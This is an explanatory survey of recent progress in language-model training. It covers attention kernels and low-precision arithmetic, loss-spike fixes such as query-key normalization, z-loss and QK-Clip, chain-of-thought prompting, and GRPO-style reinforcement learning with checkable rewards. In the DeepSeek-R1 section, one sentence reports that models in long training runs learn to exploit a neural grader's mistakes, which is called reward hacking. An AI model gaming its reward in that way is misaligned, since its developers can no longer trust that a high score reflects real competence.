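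Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that utilization can't exceed 100%, so an attention program at 71% can become at most 1.4 times faster on the same chip. Low precision has a limit too, since numbers can't have less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that optimization might give a factor of 20 over a careless first version and perhaps 3 after months of work, but not tenfold every two years. There is still plenty of optimization to do because the chips keep changing. In Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond*, 4-bit and 8-bit matrix programs written for Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached only 42% and 44% of the limit on the newer Vera Rubin.

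Byrnes's worry about double counting also applies to low precision. In a second example, a company buys chips that support shorter numbers, and its engineers adapt the training code to use them, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. Someone who credits 1.3 to hardware and another 1.3 to algorithms gets a total of 1.69, although costs fell only by a factor of 1.3. Amodei's definition of a compute multiplier makes this error easy to make, since it includes running a model more efficiently on the same hardware.

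The H100 made faster attention possible, but much of the gain over the A100 came from software. Peak speed rose about 3.2-fold from the A100 to the H100, while the best attention speed with FlashAttention-2 rose only from about 230 to 350 trillion operations a second. FlashAttention-3 raised the best speed on the H100 to 740 trillion.

Faster attention and low-precision arithmetic also made new things practical, which efficiency ratios don't measure. FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. With it, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on passages of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron-LM took with 1,024 tokens, and the longer context lowered the loss by about 0.04. The usual limit had been 2,000 tokens, but by 2023 Anthropic's Claude could handle 100,000. Nemotron 3 Ultra can handle a million. A full table of attention scores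 for a text that long would take up 2 terabytes per attention head, far more than any single GPU can hold. Other inventions also helped, such as designs that use fewer attention layers or store fewer keys and values. Low precision lets developers fit larger models into the same memory. Training in 16-bit roughly halved the total memory needed, and 4-bit numbers take about half the space of 8-bit ones.

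## Stability fixes found by monitoring training

Rounding errors and several other problems can make a large training run fail partway through. The usual sign is a loss spike, a sudden jump in a training loss that had been falling smoothly. Some spikes fade by themselves, but others do lasting damage. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which describes models of molecules, reports that the loss never recovered from a spike that nobody corrected. The software kept running, so an unnoticed spike could waste all the compute that followed. A much lower learning rate prevented the spikes but slowed training and left a higher final loss.

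Developers watch their training runs closely. The *K2-V2* team compared the loss at each step with its recent behavior and flagged unusual jumps, which immediately caught a severe spike near step 464,000. The team let narrow spikes pass but went back to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones. The *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) team, which trained a mixture-of-experts model, continuously logged optimizer and per-expert statistics and used them to choose fixes. Their full run had a single isolated spike.

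### Rewinding and skipping data

The Google team that trained PaLM dealt with loss spikes without needing to diagnose them. They returned to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the spike, and skipped the batches around the spike.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that when the PaLM team replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, the spikes did not return, so bad text in those batches could not have been the whole cause. In their own tests on smaller models, skipping the batch that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike by a few steps. Ignoring as few as 0.2% of the tokens, chosen for their high loss, removed the visible spikes, but the models then learned less well.

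DeepSeek had similar trouble with a model of 1.6 trillion weights. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rewinding let training resume, but the spikes kept coming back.

### Attention fixed on single tokens

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that image transformers with around 8 billion weights diverged after a few thousand training steps. The largest previous model of this type had 4 billion. The researchers traced the divergence to attention logits that had become extremely large, so each position gave nearly all its attention to one other position.

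If a query has two keys with logits of 1 and 0, the softmax gives them attention shares of 73% and 27%. If the query and the keys grow until the logits are 10 and 0, the shares become 99.995% and 0.005%. The gradient for these logits is proportional to the product of the two shares, which falls from 0.197 to 0.000045, so training has almost no signal for changing the shares.

The remedy, query-key normalization, applies layer normalization (LN) to the queries and keys before comparing them:

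softmax(LN(Q) LN(K)ᵀ/√k)V

Layer normalization gives a vector of k numbers a length of about √k, before any learned rescaling. The dot product of two such vectors is at most k, so after division by √k, no logit can exceed √k. In the 22-billion-weight model, k was 128, so the limit was about 11.3. Learned rescaling can raise the limit, but the logits no longer grow just because the queries and keys do.

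Normalizing both queries and keys may be unnecessary. In *QUEST* (2026), an image model with standard attention crashed at around 20,000 steps as its queries and keys grew, while a design that did not normalize both of them trained stably.

### Drifting output logits

A language model's output logits can also drift. Adding the same number to all of them changes none of the probabilities, so the usual loss does nothing to stop this. The PaLM team noticed the drift and added a penalty called z-loss:

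total loss = prediction loss + λ(ln Z)², where Z is the sum of e^(logit) over the vocabulary

The usual value of λ is 0.0001. For logits of 1, 2 and 3, ln Z is 3.41 and the penalty is 0.001. If all three logits fall by 100, the probabilities stay the same but the penalty rises to 0.93.

Researchers had earlier traced the drift to Adam. The slope of the loss for each output logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the right one. If a model gives three tokens 20%, 30% and 50%, and the third is right, the slopes are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5, which add up to zero. If gradient descent adjusted the logits directly, it would leave their average unchanged. Adam's first step would instead move all three by the same amount, two down and one up, so the average would fall.

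It was still unclear why a harmless shift could ruin a training run. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues attributed the damage to rounding. Between 64 and 128, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so logits of −100 and −100.2 both become −100, although the first token should be 22% more likely than the second. The team trained 28-million-weight models on about 570 tokens per weight, at a deliberately high learning rate. Runs with the whole output layer in BF16 failed first, followed by runs with the usual mixture of BF16 and FP32. All five runs with an FP32 output layer stayed stable, even though the logits still grew.

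They also prevented the failure by using gradient descent with momentum for the output layer alone, which keeps the sum of the slopes at zero. This fix came from the explanation of the failure, which the PaLM team did not have when it found z-loss.

### Large-model failures in small models

Few researchers can afford to rerun a failed large model. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced both kinds of logit failure in small models by raising the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, output logits drifted in a model with only 2.4 million weights. The remedies used in large models also worked in these smaller ones. A model of 1.2 billion weights trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3 with query-key normalization. Without it, the highest safe learning rate fell as models grew, which helps explain why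 developers met the problem only at scale.

They then predicted a failure before it happened:

1. They trained models of several sizes without query-key normalization and recorded the largest attention logit at step 2,000.
2. They noticed that every run with a value above 10,000 diverged.
3. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve relating this value to model size.
4. At a rate of 0.01, the curve put the next model, with 4.8 billion weights, above 10,000.
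5. They trained that model. It diverged, and its largest logit was close to the prediction.

The same approach revealed a problem that few people had documented. As models and learning rates grew, typical gradients shrank to about 10⁻⁸, the default value of ε, a small constant in Adam's denominator. Adding ε then roughly doubles the denominator, which halves the step. Cutting ε to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss of a 4.8-billion-weight model. DeepSeek later used 10⁻²⁰ for the parts of V4 that it trained with AdamW.

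Training small models at high learning rates may not reproduce every failure of large ones. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence rather than sudden spikes. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues also used high learning rates, and they caution that their results may not fully carry over to larger models trained normally.

### QK-Clip

Moonshot ran into the attention problem again when it scaled up Muon. In *Kimi K2* (2025), a test model with 53 billion weights soon had attention logits above 1,000. Query-key normalization did not suit Kimi K2's attention, which saves memory by never computing its keys in full when the model is in use. Capping the logits would have let the underlying queries and keys keep growing.

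Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each optimizer step, the code looks up S, the largest logit that an attention head produced on the current batch. If S is greater than a threshold τ, it computes

γ = τ/S

and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. Moonshot set τ to 100. If a head reaches 400, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights halve and the same inputs would now give a logit of 100. One group of key weights in Kimi K2 serves all the heads, so the code leaves it alone and multiplies the matching query weights by the full γ.

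The rule applies to each head separately because only a few heads had exploding logits. In the full run of 15.5 trillion tokens, which had no loss spikes, the largest logit quickly reached 100, stayed there for a while, and came down by itself after about 30% of the training steps. The model therefore needed the clip mainly early in training. The direct evidence that logits explode without the clip comes from the smaller test model.

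### Rounding errors inside attention

For more than two years, programmers had reported that GPT-2 training could fail suddenly with FlashAttention in BF16. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* traced the cause by replaying the same batches and changing one part of the calculation at a time. Using standard attention in only the second layer helped, as did computing the attention output more precisely in only six heads, but processing attention in one piece instead of in blocks did not.

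The error arose when several keys tied for the highest score. Subtracting the highest score, as is usual, gives each tied key a weight of exactly 1 before normalization. In the heads that failed, some of the values being added were mostly negative, and their sums tended to round downward. In one addition, −4.704 was rounded to −4.719. Rounding errors like this usually cancel out, but these were in the same direction across tokens and training steps, so they built up in the model's weights.

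The fix subtracts a different number when there is a tie, which keeps every weight below 1. In exact arithmetic, this would not change the result. A small GPT-2 trained stably for 600,000 steps with the fix. The study covered only GPT-2 models, and the fix is specific to this rounding error.

A newer version of FlashAttention had a related fault. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-weight model on 50 billion tokens. Training looked normal for the first half. Then the gradient's overall size grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 higher than in a run with FP32 attention. They froze the model partway through the failure and recomputed the gradients of two attention layers in FP32, without changing the model's predictions. The overall gradient shrank by more than a factor of 100, so nearly all of it had been numerical error.

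A known repair stopped the blow-up, but the errors in the query gradients were still larger than the gradients themselves. For each query, the gradients with respect to its attention logits should sum to zero, which cancels any value shared by all the keys. In one constructed example, these gradients are 1.003, −1, −0.003 and 0. BF16 rounds the first to 1, which leaves a sum of −0.003. All four keys have 65,536 as their first entry, so this remainder produces an error of −24 where the true query gradient is zero. Restoring the zero sum after rounding made training match FP32 attention, but each step took 4.7% longer.

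Rounding also explains the "slingshot" spikes, which researchers had mostly seen in small networks learning arithmetic and had interpreted as a feature of optimization. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) removed the spikes by computing only the logits and the loss in 64-bit numbers. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) also removed them, by correcting the standard formulas so that the correct token's gradient no longer rounds to zero when its logit is far above the rest. When Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tried this correction on their drifting language models, it delayed the failure but did not prevent it.

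### Magnitudes and causes

Engineers can log the numbers that query-key normalization, z-loss and QK-Clip control, so these fixes required training statistics but no understanding of learned internals. Researchers also need experiments, because a logged number can rise along with a failure without causing it. Wortsman and colleagues forced the attention logits of a 10-million-weight model to chosen sizes. The loss got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers. Large logits are therefore harmful in themselves, but they can also be a symptom of another problem. In the run by Chen, Dong and colleagues, inaccurate gradients pushed typical attention scores in two layers to between 40,000 and 50,000, even after the known repair. With accurate gradients, the scores were below 10. An engineer who saw only the scores might have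 capped them and never found the faulty arithmetic behind the gradients.

The GPT-2 analysis came closest to studying what a network had learned, because the failure depended on patterns that training had produced, such as tied scores and mostly negative values. Attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention, made the ties more likely. But the researchers could find and fix the error without working out how the affected heads contributed to the model's predictions.

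DeepSeek's engineers saw that spikes during V4's training always came with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that the routing, which assigns tokens to experts, seemed to make these values worse. They found two remedies by experiment. One limits the numbers inside the SwiGLU layers, keeping one factor between −10 and 10 and the gate at no more than 10. The other chooses experts using slightly older weights than the rest of the network uses. This adds about 20% to the running time, so the software turns it on only after a spike, together with a short rewind, and later turns it off. DeepSeek trained both V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. It calls the reasons these remedies work an open question.

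## Chain-of-thought and other prompting methods

Developers can also get better answers from a trained model by changing the prompt, the text they give the model to continue, without changing its weights. The best-known method is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before its answer. GPT-3 users found an early version of this method without access to the model's weights.

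### Users' experiments with GPT-3

OpenAI offered GPT-3 as an online service in 2020. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, an essay on the history of the method, the model failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. In July 2020, early GPT-3 users and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model, found that they could often get the right answer by writing a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Nobody had predicted this before the model's release.

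In *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one user described getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The user first asked the model to suggest a method, then ran two copies of it, one to pick out the first number in the list and one to keep a running total. The user struggled to find prompts that worked and almost gave up several times.

Most researchers in 2021 used few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) showed that GPT-3 could do much better with a zero-shot prompt, which contains none. They suggested that in such cases examples mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned in training.

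### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) noted in *Show Your Work* that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a model that has to answer immediately can't use more computation on a harder problem. They therefore let models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, a model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then answers 86.

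In most of their experiments, Nye and colleagues changed the weights by fine-tuning the models on worked calculations. After training on numbers with up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely at adding longer numbers, while models with one improved with size. In another test, they left the weights of a 137-billion-weight model unchanged and put four worked examples in its prompt, which raised its accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%.

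Writing out the steps did not always help. A model fine-tuned on only 374 programming problems predicted the programs' outputs correctly 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote the reasoning in ordinary sentences and put it in the examples of a few-shot prompt. A short prompt of this kind, with a single example, might read:

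> Question: A shop has 4 lamps and receives 3 boxes of 5 lamps each. How many lamps does it have now? Answer: The shop had 4 lamps. 3 boxes of 5 lamps is 15 lamps. 4 + 15 = 19. The answer is 19. Question: A farmer has 30 eggs, sells 12 and collects 7 more. How many eggs does the farmer have? Answer:

A large model tends to follow the pattern and write that 30 − 12 = 18 and 18 + 7 = 25 before it answers. In a standard few-shot prompt, the first example's answer would be just "The answer is 19."

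With eight examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Using a calculator to redo the arithmetic in the model's reasoning raised it to 58.6%. The previous record was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and combined with a second model that checked its answers.

Chain-of-thought prompting made small models less accurate. The accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Easy problems also left little room for improvement. On single-step problems, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy went from 90.9% to 88.8%.

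Results also depended on who wrote the examples. On a task that asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people may have flipped it, prompts by two team members scored 99.6% and 71.4%. Two team members failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model do it perfectly.

### One added sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." After the model wrote its reasoning, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and ran the model again to get a final answer. With this method, the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

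They tried 16 wordings on MultiArith, including these:

| Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

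Anyone could have guessed that the last two wordings would do badly, but no theory predicted that adding "be realistic and" would lower accuracy by eight points, or that stopping after "Let's think" would lower it by 21. Kojima and colleagues could only rank the wordings by testing them.

Some of the improvements reported in "Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" depended on the phrase used to ask for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding "Let's think step by step" seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. With a different answer phrase, the model scored 54.3% without the added sentence and 52.3% with it. The improvement on MultiArith was about as large with either phrase. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

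### Sampling and voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model solve each problem 40 times and chose the most common final answer. They drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, because the usual method of taking the most probable token at every step gives the same solution each time. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

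Taking a model's most common answer as its final one should work if correct solutions agree more often than incorrect ones. Suppose a model gets the right answer in 40% of its attempts, and six different wrong answers in 10% each. Out of 40 attempts, about 16 give the right answer and about 4 give each wrong one, so the most common answer is almost always right. But if a single wrong answer comes up in 50% of attempts, the most common answer will usually be wrong, and more attempts make that error more likely.

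Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability the model gave the solution, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally. Voting therefore requires only the final answers, and not knowledge of which are correct. It takes about 40 times as much computation and works only when a program can check whether two answers match.

### Automatic prompt search

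Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better wordings automatically. A year later, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) had a language model write them. The method, OPRO, works in rounds:

1. Show the model a description of the task, a few example problems, and earlier instructions with their scores.
2. Ask it to write new instructions.
3. Score each new instruction by how many problems a model solves with it.
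4. Add the new instructions and scores to the record and repeat.

*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) used the original settings of 100 rounds with eight new instructions each, so one search can try 800 instructions. Each round's prompt included the 20 best instructions so far and three example problems. The study tested the method with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion weights and with Google's Gemini Pro, and reported that small models are of limited use as optimizers.

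OPRO evaluates instructions only by their scores and can work with a model available only through an online service. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) compares it with methods such as PE2, which prompts the model to explain why the current prompt failed on some example problems. The explanation plays a role like a gradient's because it suggests how to change the prompt, but it is a guess that the model makes from the text of the wrong answers, without examining its weights.

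### Why intermediate steps help

Wei and colleagues used GSM8K to test three explanations of why chain-of-thought prompting helps. If the benefit came from extra computation alone, having the model write a row of dots before the answer should have helped, but accuracy stayed about the same as with a standard prompt. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so the benefit did not come only from activating relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped little on GSM8K, although it did help on problems with one or two steps.

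Theorists later made Nye and colleagues' argument about fixed layers more precise. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so an immediate answer can use at most 96 layers in sequence. If the model first writes 100 tokens, each can depend on the ones before it, and the longest possible sequence grows to about 9,700 layers.

Suppose a model has to give the final order of five cups after many swaps. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can do this in one pass for every list of swaps, however long. A model that writes down the order after each swap has to work out only one swap at a time. With enough intermediate tokens, a suitable transformer can in principle do any calculation that an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

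This theory explains why the reasoning has to come before the answer. It also fits the dots' failure to help, because a dot doesn't carry an intermediate result to the next step. And it suggests the method should help most with problems that need many dependent steps. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which analyzed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

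The theory shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It therefore can't explain why small models did worse with chain-of-thought prompts or why one wording scored 21 points higher than another. *NN Inner Monologue* offers a rough explanation for the small models. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time gets every step of a five-step problem right only 59% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to 95%. Breaking a problem into easier steps therefore helps only if the model is already reliable at each step. The essay also speculates that models didn't reason this way by default because the text they learned to imitate rarely includes every step.

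Chain-of-thought examples can improve a model's performance even when their reasoning is wrong. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote the reasoning in every example to make it invalid. They changed both the intermediate results and the wording that connected them, leaving little that could help solve a problem. Most of the gain remained, although the changes should have removed it or even done harm if models learned how to reason from the examples. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) also cites the finding that making the examples invalid had little effect.

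The ability to reason must therefore have come mostly from training, as Reynolds and McDonell's account of few-shot prompts suggests. The examples still have to be relevant. When Kojima and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked examples from CommonsenseQA, it scored 27.0% on MultiArith, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic examples. On a multiple-choice algebra test, the same examples lowered the score much less, from 39.0% to 31.9%, probably because they at least had the right answer format.

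None of these experiments shows what the weights compute while a model writes its reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of AI reasoning as "far from settled."

### Models that reason without being asked

Developers now train models to reason at length, so asking a model to think step by step adds little. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that such requests modestly improved the average accuracy of models without this training, but also made their answers more variable. Models trained to reason gained very little and took 20 to 80% longer to respond.

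Worked examples can make reasoning models less accurate. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that when an example and a question share much of their wording, a model often treats them as the same problem and copies the example's steps or even its conclusion. In other cases, a model fails to apply a useful idea from the example.

Written reasoning can still help a model even when prompting for it produces only a small gain. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) shows that many models reason in writing even when asked only for an answer. Under one strict instruction to show no working, 29 open models still wrote long answers a third of the time. Of 20 published comparisons, 16 did nothing to prevent this, so their "direct" answers may have included reasoning.

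Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on 398 competition mathematics problems with its built-in reasoning mode off. When asked only for the result, the model still gave long answers to 79% of the problems. The researchers also forced short answers by beginning the final answer for the model and stopping it after at most 16 more tokens. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with simply asking for an answer, and by 16.0 points compared with the forced short answers.

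The choice of comparison also changed which models seemed to benefit most, reversing the order of about one pair of models in five. On GSM8K, it reversed the apparent effect of showing a model five example questions with only their answers. The examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points when models could write freely, because they nearly stopped the models from reasoning, but raised it by 2.87 points when models were forced to give short answers.

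## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Developers can train a model to reason, rather than prompt it to, by letting it attempt problems and rewarding it when its final answer is right. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the answers, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in 2024. DeepSeek published a detailed method for training one in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025).

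### The training loop of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it directly on problems without showing it worked solutions. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions:

1. Put each question into a template that tells the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and then its answer between another.
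2. Sample 16 answers to each question.
3. Check every answer with a program. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known solution, and for code, it runs tests. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does following the format.
4. Compare each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
5. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average answers become more likely and the tokens in worse-than-average answers become less likely.

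The comparison in step 4 gives each answer a group-relative advantage. If r is the answer's reward, then

advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards, ignoring format, are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. If the four answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

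DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 updates in a row, so the weights had changed by the later updates. A safeguard called clipping stops an answer from pushing a token's probability further once that probability has moved too far from its old value.

This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It simplifies an older method, PPO, which trains a second network of about the same size to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly as well after tuning.

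R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had specified these steps. It also suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

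### What people designed

People did design almost everything surrounding the reasoning, including the problems, the grading and the length limit. DeepSeek's problem sets included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. It also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning problems, because models in long training runs learn to exploit a grader's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, both accuracy and response length jumped.

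The base model's training data already included a great deal of mathematics and code. Some web pages in the data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek did not add these on purpose. DeepSeek says this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained its main release, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples that people had helped rewrite in a conversational style. This lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and further training raised it to 79.8%. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1's vivid style of reasoning mostly reflects the company's own engineering.

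### Why wrong answers grew longer

GRPO's formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, one with 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token, while one with 1,000 tokens gets only 0.00058. Among wrong answers, training therefore favors the long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias as a possible cause of the growing responses, which many people had taken as a sign that the model was learning to think harder. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) described the same bias.

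Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second bias. A question with one right answer in 16 gets about twice the weight of a question with eight right answers in 16, because its rewards vary less. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. This stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer and kept accuracy about the same. They used it to train a model with 7 billion weights, which scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight A100 chips.

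They also found that the base models could reflect on their work before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes wrote "Aha" or "wait" and went back to check a solution. R1-Zero did this more often, but the answers in which it did were not necessarily more accurate.

### New or latent ability

If a base model can already check its work, reinforcement learning may only make it use abilities it already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

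Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises its success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 30% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school math problems it solved and found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses were not the main reason for the result. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but training on a stronger model's solutions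 raised the whole pass@k curve.

The advantage formula helps explain this limit. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, all the advantages are zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most likely to require new kinds of reasoning therefore provide no training signal, and proposes a curriculum to get around this.

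Other researchers questioned the measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and on that basis argues that the training does improve reasoning. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answers depended on its written reasoning, and concluded that rewarding answers alone is not enough to make them depend on it.

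Another reply is that longer training might change the result, a possibility Yue and colleagues had left open. The ProRL project trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), its developers argued that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model failed even after extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that this evidence came from puzzles on which the base model did poorly. It also reports a test on artificial problems designed to require new strategies, in which a model trained in stages reached a 100% pass rate.

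Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a small share of token choices accounted for most of one model's improvement. Reinforcement learning had raised the pass@1 of a model with 4 billion weights from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions.

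The substitutions affected well over 4% of the text, because each one changed what the base model wrote next. Responses became nearly twice as long. After 256 attempts, the combination had solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so the base model's variety was still useful.

Together, these studies suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, and that training designed to help it solve new problems can sometimes do so. Greater reliability is still a gain in capability, since a model that is right once in 256 attempts will probably give a wrong answer to a user who asks once.

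### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was right. Purely random rewards raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

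*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping. With a typical limit, training stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by 20%. A token that starts at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but one that starts at 90% never reaches it, because its probability would have to be 108%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so cutting off some of the upward pushes favors what the model already tends to do. Qwen tended to write code while solving math problems, and its answers with code were more often correct. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from about 65% to over 90%.

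*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributed the gains from random rewards to leaked test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the missing text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on new problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposed instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are.

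Poor prompts may also have made the starting scores too low. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 with no template, 50.6% with its usual template and 0% with R1-Zero's template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from better prompting alone.

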